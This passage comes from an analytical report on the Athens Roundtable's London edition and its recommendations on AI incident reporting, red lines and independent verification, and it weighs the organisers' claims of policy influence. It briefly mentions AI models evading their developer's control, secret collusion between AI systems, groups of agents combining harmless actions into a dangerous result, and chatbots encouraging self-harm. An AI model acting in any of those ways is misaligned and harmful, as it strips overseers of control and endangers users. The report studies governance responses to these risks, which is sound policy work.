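The proposal closely resembles Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, and the London report links to the nonprofit's website. Fathom's version is voluntary, and companies would seek certification because the seal shows that they meet a higher standard of care. The London version relies on that incentive too, but its threat to a company's licence would only work if certification were compulsory. The organisers do not explain how the incentive and the threat would fit together, or who would pay the verifiers. If developers chose and paid them, verifiers competing for customers would have a reason to be lenient.

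Some American states have since taken up the idea. Virginia ordered a study of it in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and California's legislature passed a bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

### What counts as an incident

The session on incidents covered what governments, companies and civil society need in order to report serious incidents, stop them from escalating and respond when prevention fails. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* begins with three disputes about what an incident is.

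Participants disagreed about whether an event must cause actual harm or whether near misses and hazards also count. They also disagreed about deliberate misuse, such as deepfake fraud, where the system works as intended, and about harm that no single event causes. For example, if automation quickly eliminates many jobs, some would call that the normal working of the technology, while others would want governments to record it as a harm to society.

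These choices affect what gets reported. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, but a parent intervenes in time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts alleged near-harms, so it could include this one. The OECD would class it as a hazard. It would probably not be a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, a term that covers outcomes such as death, serious damage to health and infringements of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 uses "critical safety incidents" for severe cases, such as a model that helps to create weapons of mass destruction or evades its developer's control.

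A narrow definition of an incident misses early warnings, while a broad one can overwhelm regulators with minor reports. The organisers recommend a broad definition with duties that increase with severity. Companies would have to report severe incidents immediately and could report near misses through voluntary channels. This is a reasonable answer to the dispute about near misses, but it does not settle whether mass job losses count as an incident.

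Participants also recognised that companies tend to under-report incidents when reporting is voluntary, because disclosure risks lawsuits, regulatory attention and damage to their reputation. Compulsory reporting can lead companies to file poor reports just to comply. The organisers suggest protection from competition law for companies that share safety information, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

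### Who would act on the reports

Reports are useful only if someone can understand and act on them. National AI safety institutes have much of their governments' technical expertise, but their role is to give technical support. Companies voluntarily let them test models before release, and might stop if the institutes could punish them. Regulators can impose penalties but often lack the expertise to interpret what developers tell them. Few formal arrangements connect the institutes with regulators.

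The organisers recommend keeping the roles of regulators and institutes separate, hiring more technical staff at regulators and creating formal channels between the two. They do not explain what an institute should do when its voluntary testing uncovers a violation. If it tells the regulator, companies may become less willing to give it access, which the separation is meant to prevent.

It can also be hard to tell which company is responsible. The 2022 edition had considered how to divide duties between the developer of a general-purpose model and the businesses that build on it. In London, participants said confidentiality clauses keep these companies from seeing each other's data, so each can blame another when something goes wrong. The organisers recommend minimum duties for each company in the chain. They also recommend that governments consider strict liability where fault is too hard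 to prove, which would make a company pay for harm even if nobody can show it was careless.

Other proposals come from industries with long experience of accidents. A company would write a major accident prevention policy that names specific catastrophic scenarios and explains how the company will prevent them. It would install "circuit breakers" that automatically stop a system when risk passes a set level, as stock exchanges halt trading. Companies and governments would rehearse their responses, because many existing plans are untested and staff may have forgotten their training. Governments would decide in advance who leads in an emergency and what triggers their powers.

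### Acting before harm or after it

Participants disagreed about how much to require before anything has gone wrong. Those who favoured precaution argued that AI could quickly cause large-scale harm, some of it irreversible, so companies should identify plausible incidents and plan for them before releasing a system. Those who favoured a reactive approach wanted to build rules gradually from evidence of actual incidents. They argued that precautionary rules can be burdensome and speculative, and are hard to defend politically once opponents call them "overreach".

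The organisers favour precaution and recommend that governments require companies to document plausible incidents both before and after release. The case for this is strongest where a single accident could be catastrophic, because people can only learn from early incidents if they survive them. The case for reacting afterwards is stronger for less severe harms, since regulators can correct a rule after seeing what goes wrong. Documenting what might happen is also much less of a burden on a company than a ban on its product, so the objection about cost applies more to some of the proposed red lines than to this recommendation.

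In the organisers' plan, red lines would define what must never happen, and incident reports would show whether systems were approaching or had crossed them. The reports might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to prohibit, and actual harm would give governments a stronger reason to act. This approach could work well for frequent problems such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, but it would help less with an AI-triggered nuclear launch, which has to be banned before the first incident.

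The Cooperative AI Foundation, which took part in both sessions, pointed out that several AI agents can each do something harmless and together produce a dangerous result, for example by helping to create a biological threat. Monitoring each agent separately would miss this, so the foundation wanted groups of agents to be monitored as well.

### How far the reports can be trusted

That contribution offers a rare opportunity to compare the published reports with a participant's own account. The red lines report includes secret collusion between AI systems, but not the foundation's point about individually harmless actions or its call to monitor groups of agents. The incidents report omits the foundation's warning that incidents could spread through networks of agents. These ideas may not have gathered enough support, or the organisers may have left them out for another reason. Neither report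 contains vote counts or a list of rejected ideas, so readers cannot tell which.

Anonymity also makes objections harder to weigh. Some participants warned that broad bans on children's use of AI could violate children's freedom of expression. A reader might judge that warning differently depending on whether it came from a children's rights lawyer or a company with a product to sell. The organisers also added material after the session. For example, the red lines report links to a European Commission investigation announced in 2026, and several incident proposals link to The Future Society's own earlier papers.

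Using AI to analyse the transcripts may also have introduced distortions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States and found that the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority views. An automated judge scored the summaries, and its ratings correlated only moderately with those of people (about 0.48). The study did not test deliberAIde, and The Future Society's staff, who took part in the analysis, may have corrected such errors. They have not published how they divided the work with the software or whether participants checked the result.

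The organiser, The Future Society, also had an interest in the outcome. It selected the participants, wrote the summaries and had co-launched the campaign that the red lines session was meant to advance. The Call's signatories include Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords who spoke in London, and Encode, the campaign group whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, also spoke.

The campaign now overstates the evidence by citing London as one of several workshops at which the same six risk areas "surfaced independently". The London session built explicitly on the Call, which already warned of engineered pandemics, manipulation of children and loss of human control. Participants who had read it would probably have raised the same subjects.

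The organisers also seem to have done more than write up their own position. They recorded a preference for gradual steps that fits poorly with the campaign's deadline, and they listed serious obstacles to many of the proposed bans. Both reports state that the recommendations do not represent a consensus, yet both end by describing a "growing global consensus" that some uses and behaviours of AI are incompatible with human safety and democratic values. A discussion among 76 invited experts from 16 countries is not enough to establish a global consensus.

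## What influence the organisers claim and what the record shows

The Future Society appears to have published no evaluation of the Roundtable. Its list of publications on international governance goes back to 2018 and includes takeaways from the 2022 edition, a summary of the 2025 edition and an assessment of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, but no study of what became of the Roundtable's recommendations.

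The organisers have made strong claims for the Roundtable. Their article *Facing the stakes of AI together*, published on the OECD's website shortly before the London edition, called its discussions "catalytic for policymaking, as participants connect with new people, ideas, and possibilities". The article suggests how the meeting might influence policy but gives no example of a policy that came about this way. The OECD is a partner in the event, and the article carried a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own. The Roundtable's 2022 programme called the event "the premier international, multi-stakeholder forum" on its subject and said that it aimed to create projects with "real-world practical impact".

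Claims like these can refer to *reach* (who took part), *products* (what the participants made), *uptake* (a recommendation later appears in a law, a policy or a company's practice) or *causation* (it appears there because of the Roundtable). If a minister attends a session on incident reporting and her government later requires companies to report incidents, that is reach followed by uptake. It doesn't establish causation, because she may have drafted the rule before she attended.

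### Reach and products

Programmes and speaker lists are good evidence of the reach of individual editions, since they show that senior officials attended. The organisers' running totals are hard to interpret. Their claims about how the Roundtable ranks among similar forums have less support. Idealist's *The Future Society*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs site, calls the Roundtable "the leading forum" for international dialogue on AI and the rule of law but does not compare it with any other.

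The London edition was recognised as an official event before India's AI summit, as were other meetings. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* describes another, held in New Delhi less than a week after London with India's foreign ministry as a partner. Over 200 people took part in its closed sessions, and over 1,200 attended the public ones in person or online. London had 140 participants, not counting any livestream viewers.

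Of everything credited to the Roundtable, the online course for judges has the best evidence that the Roundtable caused it. UNESCO's Prateek Sibal said publicly that the idea arose at the 2020 edition. UNESCO is a partner, so Sibal was not a neutral witness, but his statement is specific and he was in a position to know. It explains why the course exists, but doesn't show whether judges who took it now handle AI differently.

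The Roundtable also produced the 2022 manifesto on enforcing the law, but the manifesto's effect is harder to trace. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, as the manifesto had recommended, but the draft Act already contained prohibitions when the Roundtable discussed it in December 2022. The prohibitions in the final law are therefore poor evidence of the manifesto's influence.

### Recommendations that governments had already adopted

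The 2025 recommendations have the same timing problem. In its report on serious incidents, The Future Society recommends that governments set up national databases of AI incidents, and cites one that India had recently announced. It also recommends trusted intermediaries to collect sensitive reports from companies and share them in anonymous form, and cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. If India completes its database or the United States creates such an intermediary, the policy will match a London recommendation that was partly modelled on government plans.

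Other organisations often want the same policies. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported The Future Society's call for an American incident database less than three weeks after the London edition. It also named the Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI as supporters. Virginia and California have taken the idea of licensed private verifiers further, but Fathom's own proposal is at least as likely to be the source as the one made in London.

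Speakers can also bring finished policies to the Roundtable. Nathan Calvin spoke in London as general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models. A reader who found Calvin on the speaker list and the law's ideas in the London reports could easily conclude, wrongly, that the Roundtable had influenced the law.

The Future Society's clearest claim to have influenced a policy text concerns a draft UN General Assembly resolution on AI and is unrelated to the Roundtable. It sent comments on the draft and later announced that the updated text reflected its feedback. Anyone with the comments and both drafts could check this. Checking a similar claim about the Roundtable would require a dated recommendation, an earlier draft of the policy without it and a later draft with it. A statement from one of the drafters would be even stronger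 evidence.

### The Paris summit and the 55% score

The AI Action Summit of February 2025 is the best-documented case, because The Future Society and its partners had published the results of their consultation on what the summit should do. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* says that preparations for a global AI summit had never before included such extensive engagement. That may well be true, but there had been only two earlier summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

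The Future Society's *Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?* later reportedly judged that the summit had carried out 55% of the consultation's recommendations. Any such percentage depends heavily on how the assessor counts partial success. On the environment, for example, the consultation had asked for a public ranking of AI models and mandatory efficiency standards. The summit produced a coalition for sustainable AI, led by France and two UN agencies. techUK, a British technology trade association, wrote in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* that the coalition was to encourage dialogue and joint projects. An assessor could reasonably count this as a success, half a success or a failure. An unweighted score would also give a new discussion group the same value as a binding standard.

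On global governance, the summit's declaration called for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, lists three concerns that the consultation had established: thresholds for AI risk, corporate accountability for commitments, and the inclusion of civil society. The think tank organised a side event on the third with The Future Society and others on 11 February, during the summit. The Future Society later published a survey in which 44 civil society organisations ranked ten governance mechanisms, so it evidently did not think the summit had settled the matter.

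Even a carefully calculated score would measure how closely the summit matched the consultation, not what the consultation caused. Some of what people asked for, such as regular scientific reports on AI, was already under way. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park had set up a panel to write an International AI Safety Report, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, which hosted the Roundtable's London edition. An assessor could count that report towards the score even though the consultation had no part in creating it. The French presidency was also a partner in the consultation and may have planned some of the measures before anyone voted.

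The score is even weaker evidence of the Roundtable's influence, because the public had finished voting a month before the Paris edition took place. Finding out what the meeting added would require identifying proposals that first arose there and looking for them in the summit's results. The Future Society, which made the assessment, also had a stake in the result because it ran both the expert consultation and the Roundtable. However, a score of 55% is not especially flattering, which makes it less likely that the organisation was simply advertising its success.

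### Three recommendations and the events of 2026

The London edition's first big test was the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which it had helped to prepare. The Future Society took part in the summit and its side events. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reported a shift from AI safety towards the spread of AI, its adoption and its benefits for development. The Roundtable had chosen a different main subject. The United States endorsed the summit's declaration, which Brookings took as a sign that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global structures for governing AI. This fits the London participants' view that governments would not soon accept binding international limits, but it gave little help to a campaign for such limits.

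**Shared incident reporting** has made some progress. Participants in London had discussed secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the Call has no deadlines. The promise resembles the London recommendation, but no source connects the two.

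A promise to share alerts also leaves open when to send one. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. They proposed a framework that countries could use as a common reference while each responded under its own laws. Caio Machado of The Future Society, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the organisation's May 2026 report on cross-border incident infrastructure. According to *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Machado is an affiliate, that report sets out six pillars for such a system and judges existing ways of sharing risks across borders to be inadequate. The paper and the report show that The Future Society kept working on the subject after London, but not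 that a government had taken up its ideas.

**Common red lines** have made less progress. The Paris Call sets no common limits on risk. In February 2026 The Future Society raised the subject at an expert workshop and concluded that enforceable red lines would require agreed thresholds, ways to verify compliance and a diplomatic coalition. It thought progress on all three was achievable.

Thirty countries and the European Union did form a coalition of some kind, having endorsed a separate Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by 6 November. The Future Society responded with five recommendations, beginning with agreement on verifiable rules and work on ways to check them. So less than two months before the red lines campaign's end-of-2026 deadline, The Future Society was still asking governments to take the first step. It had also moved verification to the start, whereas most London participants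 had been willing to leave lasting enforcement until later.

**Holding companies to their own safety promises** was less settled in London. The incidents report leaves open whether voluntary commitments can ever replace legal duties, but on accountability it favours enforceable obligations for each company involved in building and using a system. In February 2026, the month The Future Society published that report, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement criticising the company later cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

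Anthropic's decision supports the argument for enforceable duties, because it shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. It also shows that taking part in the Roundtable commits a company to little, since Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic had spoken in London two months earlier. But the decision is not evidence that the Roundtable failed to persuade Anthropic of anything, because the published reports do not record what the company's staff argued or agreed to.

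### What hosts, participants and critics have said

Most outside accounts of the Roundtable come from organisations that helped put it on. In 2023 the Elliott School called the Washington edition a summit on ethical AI development and governance, but one of the school's institutes was among more than a dozen co-sponsors. George Washington University's *Public and Private Leaders Gather at GW for Athens Roundtable* (2023) quotes the university's president, Ellen Granberg, on how well its location connects science with law and policy. Her remark praises the host and does not mention any policy that the meeting changed.

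The Cooperative AI Foundation said one of the London edition's great successes was bringing together people with different experience, including many from diplomacy, law and international relations. The foundation had hosted the speakers' reception, so it was not independent either, but it had a practical reason to value such a mix because it researches how AI systems and people cooperate. Another participant, an organisation that had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, valued the closed sessions as a place to discuss the hardest questions in an atmosphere of trust. Both were describing the event's reach and the quality of the conversation.

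The harshest criticism of international AI meetings targets the government summits. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025) argued that the summits "are not meant to have any real impact" and mainly raise the host country's profile. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called for an end to polite declarations and non-binding commitments. The AI Now Institute (2026), which studies the power of technology companies, warned that voluntary schemes can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It also objected that the summits' formal commitments focus on future risks from the most advanced AI and cover work, competition and children's online safety much less.

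Some of this applies to the Roundtable, which can only make recommendations and has tied its last two editions to the summits. If a summit produces only voluntary promises, a preparatory meeting will struggle to achieve more through it. AI Now's point about neglected subjects applies less to the London edition, which had a plenary session on children and discussed whether mass job losses should count as an incident. DFRLab's complaint could support the case for the Roundtable. DFRLab wrote that weak summits might be tolerable if people could work on solutions in another, more inclusive setting, but that none existed. The Roundtable tries to provide one, though its closed sessions are by invitation.

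The organisers say they hold the Roundtable because the people who need to agree on AI governance do not often speak to each other, and because candid conversation can reveal common ground even when governments are cooperating less. This is plausible, and it would be unfair to expect a one-day meeting to produce a treaty. Influence is also hard to see from outside, because an official may use an idea from the meeting without saying where it came from. The Chatham House Rule only partly explains the lack of evidence, because an official could still say that a discussion in London had changed a bill.
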